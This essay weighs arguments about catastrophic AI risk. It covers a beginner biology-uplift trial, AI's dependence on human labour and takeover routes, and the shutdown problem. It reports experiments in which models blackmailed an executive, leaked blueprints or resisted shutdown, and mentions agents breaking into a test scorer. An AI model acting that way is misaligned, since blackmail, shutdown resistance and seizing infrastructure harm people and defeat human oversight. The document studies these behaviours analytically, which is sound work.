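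People still chose the goal and set the limits. They also improved some of the ingredients when they gave GPT-5 internet access, so the largest jump in performance can't be credited to the model alone. According to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026), other scientists had not yet reviewed the results. A service like this removes the need for manual skill, but it gives the company running it a chance to ask what the work is for and to refuse.

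### A trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence on how much language models help beginners comes from a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 76 to use the internet without any language model. The models ran without the filters developers add to block dangerous biology questions.

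From June to August 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all. They worked with materials chosen to be safe on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and they had to pick what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

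Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. The table compares the result with their planning assumptions and with forecasts by specialists and by people with a strong record of prediction.

| Share completing the core tasks | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
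| Forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

A difference of one person could easily be chance. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models greatly lowering or greatly raising the success rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people finishing, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

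They therefore ran a further, unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that a model makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical assumptions hold, was 0.74 to 2.62. This range includes 1, which would mean no effect, and lower values, which would mean that a model makes people less likely to succeed, but the analysis put the chance of some benefit at 85.5%. If a beginner had a 10% chance of managing a task alone, a factor of 1.42 would raise it to about 14%.

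Models seemed to help most with keeping cells alive in culture. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 stages across four of the tasks, and for 21 of those stages, a larger share of the group with models reached the stage.

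Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor. But more than half of the internet-only group taught themselves, which supports Jia and colleagues' view that beginners can acquire basic skills quickly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Demonstrations apparently convey some things that written advice does not, but people can watch them without a teacher present.

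### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) show in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models gave a lot of wrong advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge may not fully explain the low completion rates. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations for a task that involved assembling DNA. The first step of that task, choosing the right pieces and method, can be done entirely on a computer.

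In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials appeared to have requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task, so the main difficulty seemed to be the lab work. But many had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 people used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

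The 29 may have been the more careful participants, in which case the others would have done worse than 41% even with good advice. SecureBio also develops written biology tests, so it has some stake in whether written ability matters. Still, about half of the people who got as far as ordering materials failed before their manual skill could make a difference. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and cope better with badly worded questions. Improving the models reduces failures caused by bad advice but not those caused by a lack of manual skill.

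The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. Its pooled estimate makes an average benefit much above 2.6-fold unlikely for those models, but sets no such limit for later ones. The trial also did not test trained biologists, who are better at asking precise questions and rejecting wrong answers. A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed, such as finding a laboratory and materials and combining the separate tasks into one process, but would not have to stop after 156 hours.

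Earlier laboratory studies are too small to add much. Hong and colleagues describe them as pilots with ten participants or fewer. One of them, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), recruited staff at Los Alamos. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. One of the trial's organisers, in a post for METR (2026), proposes repeating such trials about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

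### Why written scores may not carry over to the bench

Models already outscore specialists on some written biology tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio published in 2025, covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while recent models working alone scored 55–61%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested beginners on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four sets that experts also attempted.

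Zhang's result and Hong's are compatible, because whoever writes a question has already chosen which observations to include. Suppose an experienced baker asks an adviser why a loaf collapsed when the oven door was opened after ten minutes. The question includes the observation that matters. A beginner who doesn't know that the door is important asks only why the bread is flat, so the adviser can only list possible causes. The beginner then has to choose among them, carry out the remedy and notice whether it worked. Experts write the questions in virology tests, so a high score shows that a model can answer an expert's questions, but not necessarily that it can guide a beginner.

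Even in tasks done on a screen, users often get less from a model than it can provide. Beginners with a model scored only 28% on the virology test, according to the Hindustan Times, and Zhang found that models alone often did better than the people they were helping. In Hong's trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture, although many laboratory problems are easier to show than to describe. Some developers' scores also leave out pictures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the text questions of the virology test, excluding 172 that require images.

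Developers nonetheless use written tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Several have set thresholds, such as the ability to help people with little scientific training make a biological weapon. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule this out. A low score is fairly good evidence that a model can't help much, since a model that fails a written test is unlikely to guide someone successfully through the practical work. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) still reported such results, with its model scoring at or below similar open models on two written biology tests. But as METR's post points out, the leading models now outperform experts on most such tests, so the tests can no longer clearly rule out that these models could help.

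Being unable to rule something out is much weaker than having shown it. In Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on a planning exercise with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, but the assessors judged none of the plans fully viable. The exercise was also only a written one. A sceptic can accept the precautions because of the harm a mistake could do, and still deny that they are evidence of what happens in a laboratory.

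### Chips, power and repair

AI depends on physical labour to exist as well as to do harm. Its chips come from factories that need specialists, purified materials and machines from many countries. Data centres need electricity and cooling, and somebody has to replace the parts that fail. If everyone vanished tomorrow, AI systems would soon stop running because nobody would keep the power on. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument probably applies here too. A system that seized a chip factory but lost the engineers might have every document and still have to rediscover what the engineers knew.

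AI's need for human labour protects people only from some catastrophes. It doesn't prevent deliberate misuse, since a terrorist who wants to start an epidemic doesn't need the data centres to survive it. It also doesn't stop a system that causes mass death by mistake or without planning for its own future. It does protect against a system that plans well to keep itself running, because killing its workforce would defeat that goal until it had a replacement.

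An AI system could take lasting control from humans without killing the workforce. Governments have always depended on farmers and miners, and many have ruled them without their consent. An AI system that controlled enough money or weapons could depend on human technicians in the same way. The technicians would have power over it only if they knew what they were working for and could refuse together. A strike at one power station would achieve little if others kept running.

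AI's dependence on human labour could also end. In *The industrial explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages by which AI might transform physical production. They think the first, in which AI directs human workers, could raise output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. The last stage is nanotechnology, manufacturing at the scale of molecules, and they think the available physical labour could eventually double in days. They expect all this to start later than the rapid improvement of AI itself and to go more slowly at first. They note that many routes to an AI takeover involve controlling new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth could bring a takeover sooner.

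*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Suppose, for illustration, that replacing the essential human workers takes 100 million capable robots, and that there are 100,000 to start with. At Binder's rate, this thousandfold increase would take about ten doublings, or about ten years.

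That calculation starts from an economy that no longer needs people, and reaching that point may be the slow part. Robots still have trouble handling cups and boxes, and a factory that is 99% automated stops if nobody can do the last 1%. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note, and their fastest figures depend on technology that doesn't exist. The IMF (2025) published a more cautious essay in its magazine, which says that AI may rival steam, electricity and computing but that history suggests its full economic impact will take time. The essay is about technological revolutions in general and doesn't address Forethought's argument. A defender of that argument could say that earlier machines didn't help redesign the factories around them. But mines, power lines and chip factories take years to build even when the design is finished.

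The need for human labour therefore looks like a delay rather than a permanent barrier, unless there is some physical work that machines can never learn. Nobody has shown that such work exists, and AI developers and robot makers are spending heavily to automate as much physical work as they can. The delay could still be very useful, because it would give people time to watch who is building robot factories and keep control of the power supply. A system that tried to take over too early would also risk being switched off by the people it needed.

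## Does a system without a body have drives of its own?

A system has a reason to avoid shutdown only if it has an aim that shutdown would frustrate. Many sceptics doubt that a machine without a body could have such an aim. If they are right, even a very capable system would not turn against people on its own, although someone could still misuse it.

### Wanting as a product of life

A human body must keep its temperature, blood sugar, water and oxygen within narrow limits to survive, a process called homeostasis. Hunger, thirst and pain push an animal to act before it reaches a limit. On this view, evolution built fear, rivalry and ambition on these drives, because animals that escaped predators and won mates left more offspring. A language model has no metabolism to maintain and no ancestors that survived by caring about their own survival, so it should be indifferent to whether it runs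 tomorrow.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and LeCun made the evolutionary part of this case in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019). They compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal survive but don't give it an urge to dominate. Intelligence and dominance went together among our primate ancestors, so people expect the same of machines. Elephants and orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet mainly the males fight for dominance, and they do so over mates. AI never went through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun conclude that its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly blames the fear on a "muzzy conception of intelligence" that confuses intelligence with a will to power.

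Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio developed the part of the objection about the body in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They asked what would allow a machine to care about what it does, and proposed robots made of soft, vulnerable materials that would have to regulate their own internal state. They thought such robots might have an equivalent of feelings. This supports the sceptics about chatbots but is less reassuring about later machines, because Man and Damasio proposed a way to build one with a stake in its own survival.

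The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on being alive. If he is right, a language model feels nothing when someone shuts it down. But his thesis is about experience, and a system might pursue a goal without feeling anything. The computer scientist Mark Bishop goes further and denies that machines can form goals.

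In an essay on Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, Pinker himself describes a way of pursuing goals that doesn't require a living body. He explains how laws, customs and media can act as feedback that helps a whole society pursue certain goals. An autopilot uses feedback too, measuring its altitude and correcting any error. A sceptic can rightly answer that the autopilot's goal belongs to the engineers, but that doesn't settle what else a machine might do to reach a goal that people gave it.

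### A robot that fetches coffee

Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom, in his 2012 paper, argued that a few instrumental goals, meaning goals pursued as a means to something else, would help with almost any final goal. Staying in operation is the standard example. Stuart Russell illustrates it with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off.

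A small planning problem shows how this works. Suppose a robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. On 10% of trips, someone switches it off along the way. If it stays on, it delivers the coffee 95% of the time. It can also block the switch before setting out, but the delay lowers its success rate to 92%. (All these figures are invented.) Its expected scores are:

Go straight for the coffee: 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

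Block the switch first: 1.00 × 0.92 = 0.92

A program that picks the action with the higher score will block the off switch, even though survival isn't part of the score. It doesn't need to fear death to do this. Once the coffee arrives, the switch no longer affects the score, so the program has no further reason to keep it blocked.

With these numbers, blocking is worthwhile only if the chance of a shutdown is above about 3%. Russell has in mind the case where blocking has no downside, so any chance of a shutdown would make it worthwhile.

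The result also depends on what else the robot values. Suppose that half the people who reach for the switch have noticed a child in the robot's path, and that carrying on would then score −3. Blocking the switch now has an expected score of 0.95 × 0.92 − 0.05 × 3, or about 0.72, so the robot scores higher by leaving the switch alone. This works only if the robot counts the child's injury as a loss and realizes that people often have good reasons for stopping it.

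In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) uses similar considerations to challenge the argument for existential risk. A system may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes, and staying on can help with one while damaging another. The argument must also show that a system would resist shutdown when staying on would cause a catastrophe, even though a catastrophe would ruin most goals.

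Formal results don't fully close this gap. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent their shutdown button being pressed. One condition is that the agent cares about what happens after it tampers with the button, but not about the tampering itself. Thorstad replies that a request can change what an agent prefers. For example, his dog would like to eat something disgusting off the pavement, but drops it when told to. He adds that the dog doesn't always obey, but it isn't a danger to him.

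Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár argue that a trained system would probably avoid shutdown in an unfamiliar situation with many ways to carry on and only one way to shut down. They assume that every set of rewards consistent with the system's training is equally likely to be the one it learned, and most of those sets reward carrying on more than shutting down. Thorstad objects that learning doesn't work like this, because what is learned carries over to new situations. For example, a person who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, despite never having met that situation.

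Thorstad is right that the coffee example doesn't show that a catastrophe would follow. But his replies rely on the machine having learned to care about people's wishes, or at least to take their warnings seriously. Whether training reliably achieves that is a separate question from whether the machine has a body.

### The 2019 exchange

When LeCun shared the *Terminator* article on Facebook, several prominent researchers argued about exactly this point. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread. Russell wrote that in his example the robot will disable anyone who might switch it off, without hatred or any built-in survival instinct, and called this "a simple mathematical observation". LeCun gave five replies:

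1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, its reason for preserving itself disappears.
2. People would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards.
3. Designers could add new terms to the objective when they saw bad behaviour, much as education and laws shape people.
4. Any machine would be vulnerable to physical attack.
5. A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power.

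The first reply is correct about coffee, but it doesn't apply to a goal with no natural end, such as another participant's example of making as much money as possible on the stock market. The other four replies concern people's ability to prevent or stop the behaviour. LeCun said he understood Russell's argument but thought it relevant only in a "fantasy world" where brilliant designers were also ridiculously careless. He compared the argument to a warning that cars without brakes would kill people. He added that instrumental goals are much weaker motives than built-in ones, but his main defence had shifted from machines' motives to engineers' precautions.

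The coffee robot illustrates the disagreement about safeguards. If the designers subtract 0.1 from its score for blocking the switch, that option falls to 0.82 and the robot goes straight for the coffee. Suppose there is also a back corridor where nobody can reach the switch, and the robot succeeds 90% of the time that way. It will take the corridor, because the penalty doesn't cover it. LeCun would add another term to the objective. Richard Mallah, who took Russell's side, replied that there are too many such exceptions to list.

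Zador objected that killing people would be a strange way for a robot to avoid being switched off, since they might retaliate. He compared it to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638. He said a robot powerful enough not to worry about retaliation could just put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid.

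Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks after the harmful effects became clear. LeCun took this as evidence that people correct bad objectives, while Russell took it as evidence that capable people give powerful systems bad objectives in the first place. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might accept a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell wouldn't when the risk was existential. Bengio also worried that one reckless or greedy person could release a dangerous system even if everybody else knew how to build a safe one.

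The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, later complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that the participants should have debated how *probable* power-seeking is. The criticism is fair, because Russell's example proves the behaviour is possible and LeCun's brakes suggest it is preventable, but neither establishes how often it will occur.

Another of LeCun's arguments fits current systems poorly. He wrote in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because systems were trained in advance and then carried out their task without being able to depart from it spontaneously. Current agents choose their own intermediate steps, and those in the Hugging Face incident chose a break-in, mainly to find out how a test's scorer worked.

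### Aims learned from text and from reward

Russell's robot calculates an explicit score, but a language model has no scoring formula written into it, so whether the coffee argument applies to the model depends on what it has learned. Two parts of its training could produce goal-directed behaviour even though it has no body.

The first possible source of drives is imitation. Much of the text a model learns to continue is about people and characters who want things. To continue a story in which a ship's crew plans to disconnect the computer, a model has to predict what the computer would do, and famous precedents include HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique from the UK's AI Security Institute, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) note that the training data also includes human schemes to deceive others and gain power. They think models could copy and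 generalize these schemes, and that later safety training may only partly suppress this.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a direct test of whether written examples can instil such behaviour. The researchers trained models on answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving. One answer to "Are you alive?" was that the model isn't alive biologically, but that shutting it down would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The researchers then tested the models in 36 new scenarios, and a separate judge scored self-preservation from 1 to 10. One conversation scored 8 because the model clearly argued for its own survival, though it didn't refuse or deceive anyone. Because the researchers taught this behaviour on purpose, the experiment shows that text can be enough to produce it, but not that ordinary training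 does.

The second source is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for finishing tasks and so strengthens whatever habits help it finish. Summerfield and colleagues point out that agents already set themselves useful intermediate goals that nobody requested, such as downloading a software library to solve a coding problem. A model that has learned to work around obstacles might also try to work around a shutdown that would interrupt its task. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) concludes that a system trained to pursue goals well may act in ways that keep it running once it has tools and enough information about its situation, even if nobody intended this. But it adds that no experiment has shown a survival drive comparable to an animal's.

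If the behaviour comes from imitation, it should vary with the role and story in the prompt. If it comes from a habit of finishing tasks, it should disappear when shutdown would no longer prevent the system from finishing one.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an AI that monitors email at a fictional company. In the blackmail scenario, Alex reads emails showing that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and is having an affair. In the leak scenario, an apparent competitor asks for confidential blueprints.

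The researchers varied whether they gave Alex a goal, such as serving American interests, that conflicted with the company's new direction, and whether Alex faced replacement. The table shows how often selected models did the harmful thing in 100 runs of each version, with averages calculated from the results for all 16 models.

| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: goal conflict only |
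|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Average of all 16 | 62% | 33% | 60% |

When there was no conflict or threat, no model blackmailed anyone and only one run leaked anything, so the models were responding to the situation rather than misbehaving at random.

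The leaks can't be due to self-preservation, because the emails guaranteed that Alex would keep running and made clear that leaking would not increase its influence. An assigned goal was enough to cause the leaks. GPT-4.1's results fit this explanation particularly well, since it blackmailed only when it had a conflicting goal.

The results in the middle column are harder to explain by the coffee argument. In that version, Alex had no assigned goal, and the emails described its replacement as a better system with the same priorities. A system that acted only to further the company's work should have accepted the change. Yet nine of the 16 models blackmailed the executive in at least a quarter of the runs. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others made up rules that permitted them to protect themselves or doubted that the replacement had the same priorities. Anthropic could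 not tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire for self-preservation and how much from bad reasoning or suspicion of the setup.

The wording of the prompt may explain part of the self-preservation effect. TheZvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, passes on an informal test suggesting that the effect depended on a single line about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity in other scenarios, where adding a sentence that stressed the task, the model's own value or its long-term interests increased the rate of risky choices in every model tested. We would expect this if the models are imitating characters, since a small change in the prompt changes the character being imitated. This is only partly reassuring, because people also write careless prompts in real offices.

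Anthropic had also designed the scenarios to make harm likely. The researchers closed off the honest alternatives and revised the prompts until their own models misbehaved more often. They knew of no such case in real use when they published. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary AI office assistant would resort to blackmail.

Two further results make it harder to argue that the models blackmailed only because they recognised the scenario as a test. When directly instructed not to use personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 37% of runs, down from 96%. In another version, the researchers asked the model to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that what a model writes about its beliefs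 may not reflect what drives its behaviour, but this difference is the opposite of what we would expect if models misbehaved only when they thought nothing was at stake.

### Shutdown during a maths test

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test in 2025. Its researchers gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad's account of the 2026 paper, which covers 13 models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, it still resisted in 2% of runs.

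Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. The team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro under each of several conditions. The team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to save or submit unfinished work.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
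|---|---|
| Shutdown notice during the task | 7% |
| Same, with advance instructions to comply | 84% |
| Same, with shutdown clearly given priority | 100% |
| Same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

The clearer instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini in 500 runs each. Resistance disappeared once the instructions covered what to do about the unfinished maths, as we would expect if it came from a habit of finishing tasks. A model with a strong survival drive should have resisted when told that it would be wiped.

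Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The team also didn't test Grok 4, the model that resisted shutdown most often in Palisade's study. In many of the runs where Gemini failed to comply, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle, so this may be a poor test of what it would do if the threat seemed real.

In the comments, one reader argued that the model may well have recognized that avoiding shutdown would help, but given more weight to explicit instructions. He thought developers could patch each bad behaviour they think of while the underlying reasoning grows stronger with more training on long tasks. One of the researchers replied that the results could be explained by a narrow version of this reasoning, in which shutdown obstructs the task at hand, without any general urge to survive. The reader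 answered that the narrow version worried him because the same reasoning would apply to task after task. Both explanations fit the data, and neither requires a drive like an animal's.

### Having a drive and behaving as if one did

Summerfield and colleagues compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were excited when a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest sequence was 16 signs asking for an orange. Terrace found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs.

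They argue that studies of scheming AI rely too much on anecdotes, often lack proper control conditions, don't clearly define scheming, and describe the results in language that assumes the models have beliefs and desires. They suggest repeating the shutdown conflict with a harmless story. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver between the two, and nobody would take that as evidence of a threat to humanity. They also point out that an actor who plays a gangster convincingly has not revealed a wish to hurt anyone.

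Some of these criticisms apply less to the experiments above, since Anthropic included a control condition and Google DeepMind's study is close to the comparison that Summerfield and colleagues want. The actor comparison is a good reason not to infer a lasting desire from a single performance. But unlike an actor, an agent that plays a blackmailer can send the threat if it has access to a real email account. Lawfare similarly argues that the threat of replacement and the incentives it creates best explain what the models did in Anthropic's experiments, whether or not they had "true" intentions.

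The distinction still matters for predicting what a system will do next. A drive to survive should persist when survival serves no task, and should withstand clear instructions to shut down. In the maths test, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini showed no such persistence. Some models in the blackmail study acted to save themselves without an assigned goal. This is the best evidence here for something more than a habit of finishing tasks, though the prompt may have suggested that behaviour.

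*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same results in real use. The review covered systems available up to mid-2025, so its findings may not hold for the agents of late 2026.

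Proof that no model has a survival drive would rule out only one motive for harm. During the Hugging Face incident, a few agents ended their own runs to gather information for the others. A survival instinct would be unlikely to produce that behavior, yet the attack went ahead.

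## How missing grounding could make a system more dangerous

Someone who accepts the sceptics' premise that AI does not understand the world could conclude that this makes AI more of a threat, just as a guard dog is more dangerous if it can't tell a burglar from a postman. The danger could come from mistakes, if people let such a system make decisions it is unfit to make. It could also come from missing values, if a system that has never lived as people do has no sense of what matters to them.

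### Machines that misread a situation

In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, the computer scientist Mark Bishop accepts Searle's Chinese Room argument and contends that computers also lack consciousness and mathematical insight. He concludes that machines will never match the whole of human thought, and that a person working with an AI will always be more capable than the AI alone. He sees no reason a robot would try to subjugate people unless an engineer programmed it to. Yet he thinks AI already poses an existential threat, which he calls "Artificial Stupidity".

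Bishop is mainly worried about weapons that fire without a human decision. The laws of war require soldiers to tell fighters from civilians, to respond in proportion and to use force only when necessary. He quotes an example from Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother runs towards her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognize her fear and the children's game, but a machine might register only one person running towards it and two people with guns, and open fire.

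That would be a terrible mistake, but a local one. To get from there to an existential threat, Bishop relies on escalation. In April 2011, two automatic pricing programs on Amazon competed with each other until a modest scholarly book about flies cost $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. Suppose that one program always charges 30% more than its rival and the other always charges 1% less (these figures are invented). If each sets its price by a multiple of the other's, a and b, then a starting price p₀ becomes, after n rounds,

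p₀ × (ab)ⁿ

Here ab is 1.30 × 0.99, or about 1.29, so a $50 book passes $23 million in 52 rounds. Either rule might make sense for a shop whose competitors are people. The price keeps rising because ab is greater than 1 and nobody is checking it.

Two armies of automatic weapons could escalate in the same way if each answered an attack with a slightly larger one. Bishop fears that a minor incident on the border between North and South Korea could grow into a nuclear confrontation this way. But his evidence is thin, because the 2010 news report he quotes describes South Korea's armed robots as an experiment and says that people in a nearby command centre operated them remotely. A border clash would also become a nuclear war only if somebody launched the missiles or had allowed a machine to launch them. People who understood what they were doing have escalated wars too, so better understanding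 would not remove the danger.

Bishop's argument exposes a weakness in the claim that incompetent systems are harmless. A system that often makes mistakes would probably fail at a plot to seize power, because many steps have to go right, but a single mistake can cause an accident. If a system misreads a radar signal and has the authority to respond, its poor understanding makes a disaster more likely.

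Whether the mistake stays local depends mostly on what people have connected the system to. The runaway book price did no harm unless somebody bought the book. A mistake could become catastrophic if it set off other mistakes, or if many systems made it at once, in a setting where it could kill huge numbers of people before anyone could step in. The Hugging Face incident had some of these features, since the agents could spread a false belief on their message board and hundreds of them joined the attack. The damage was limited partly because they attacked a company's servers rather than, say, its power supply.

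### People who trust fluent text

A mistake can also do harm because people act on it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". The paper calls such a system a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by chance. Readers naturally form a picture of who is addressing them and what that person means, even when no person wrote the text, so they may trust fluent text more than it deserves.

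Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software mistranslated his Facebook post. He had written "good morning" in Arabic, but the software translated it as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. A clumsy translation might have made the police suspicious of the software. Bender and colleagues point out that fluent output can remove the cues that would warn a reader about an error, especially in longer passages.

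This means a more accurate system can mislead people more often. Suppose an early model is wrong 10% of the time, and its users catch nine errors out of ten because they check its work. Errors then get through in 1% of cases. A later model is wrong only 2% of the time, but its users have grown to trust it and catch only one error in ten, so errors get through in 1.8% of cases. The figures are invented, but more errors get through whenever the share that users miss grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Here the share missed grows by a factor of nine, while the error rate shrinks by a factor of five.

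Bender and colleagues also claimed that a language model's text does not rest on "any model of the world". Researchers have since found representations of maps and game boards inside trained models, which are hard to reconcile with that claim. Their warning about trust still applies, because even a system with a decent model of the world makes mistakes.

Most of the harms the paper lists, such as stereotypes, abusive language and leaks of personal information, fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk used here. The most serious harm it lists is extremist recruitment. Earlier researchers had shown that GPT-3 could write as a conspiracy theorist, and extremists could fill message boards with such text so that a newcomer felt surrounded by like-minded people. This could lead to violence, though people would have to commit it rather than the system.

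Misplaced trust becomes more dangerous when everyone trusts the same system. Suppose a hundred power companies each ask an adviser whether a new setting is safe, and each adviser has a 1% chance of wrongly saying yes. If the advisers are independent, the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.01¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. If all the companies ask one model and get the same answer, the chance is 1%. Real advisers are never fully independent, since engineers learn from the same textbooks. A company can also test a setting before using it. Still, shared reliance on one model is a more plausible way for an ordinary error to reach a very large scale than a single bad translation.

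### A rule against harm needs a concept of harm

A system with good judgement about facts could still be dangerous if it had no grasp of what counts as harm. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) consider Isaac Asimov's rule that no robot may injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A system needs the concepts of injury and harm to follow exactly that rule. If its concepts are alien, meaning that none of them match ours, we can't even state the rule to it.

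Cappelen and Dever imagine a community where life expectancy is falling and nobody knows why. An AI given medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records finds a crucial factor and points to signs of it in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a disease that nobody has named yet, or something that fits no human category. A system that sorts the world in such ways might have nothing that corresponds to "harm". Output in English would not rule this out if, as Cappelen and Dever think, an AI could use our words to express its own contents.

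They do not conclude that safety rules are hopeless. They suggest two ways to deal with alien concepts:

- Bridging means finding a concept of ours that corresponds to the system's concept closely enough to be useful. "Ouch" and "I am in pain" differ in meaning, on some theories, because one expresses pain and the other reports it. But anyone who hears "ouch" can work out the matching report.
- Integration means learning to use the system's concept ourselves. Defining a new word, "gloobish", as whatever the system detects when its red light flashes is easy but doesn't help much, because we still wouldn't know what the system had detected. People would have to acquire the concept in whatever way gives it its meaning.

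For the rule against harm, Cappelen and Dever propose checking whether facts about human flourishing help give the system's alien concept its meaning. Researchers would also ask what role the distinction between a flourishing life and a miserable one plays in our own thinking, and look for something in the system with a similar role. This is a plan for research that engineers can't yet apply, and it assumes that a near match would be good enough.

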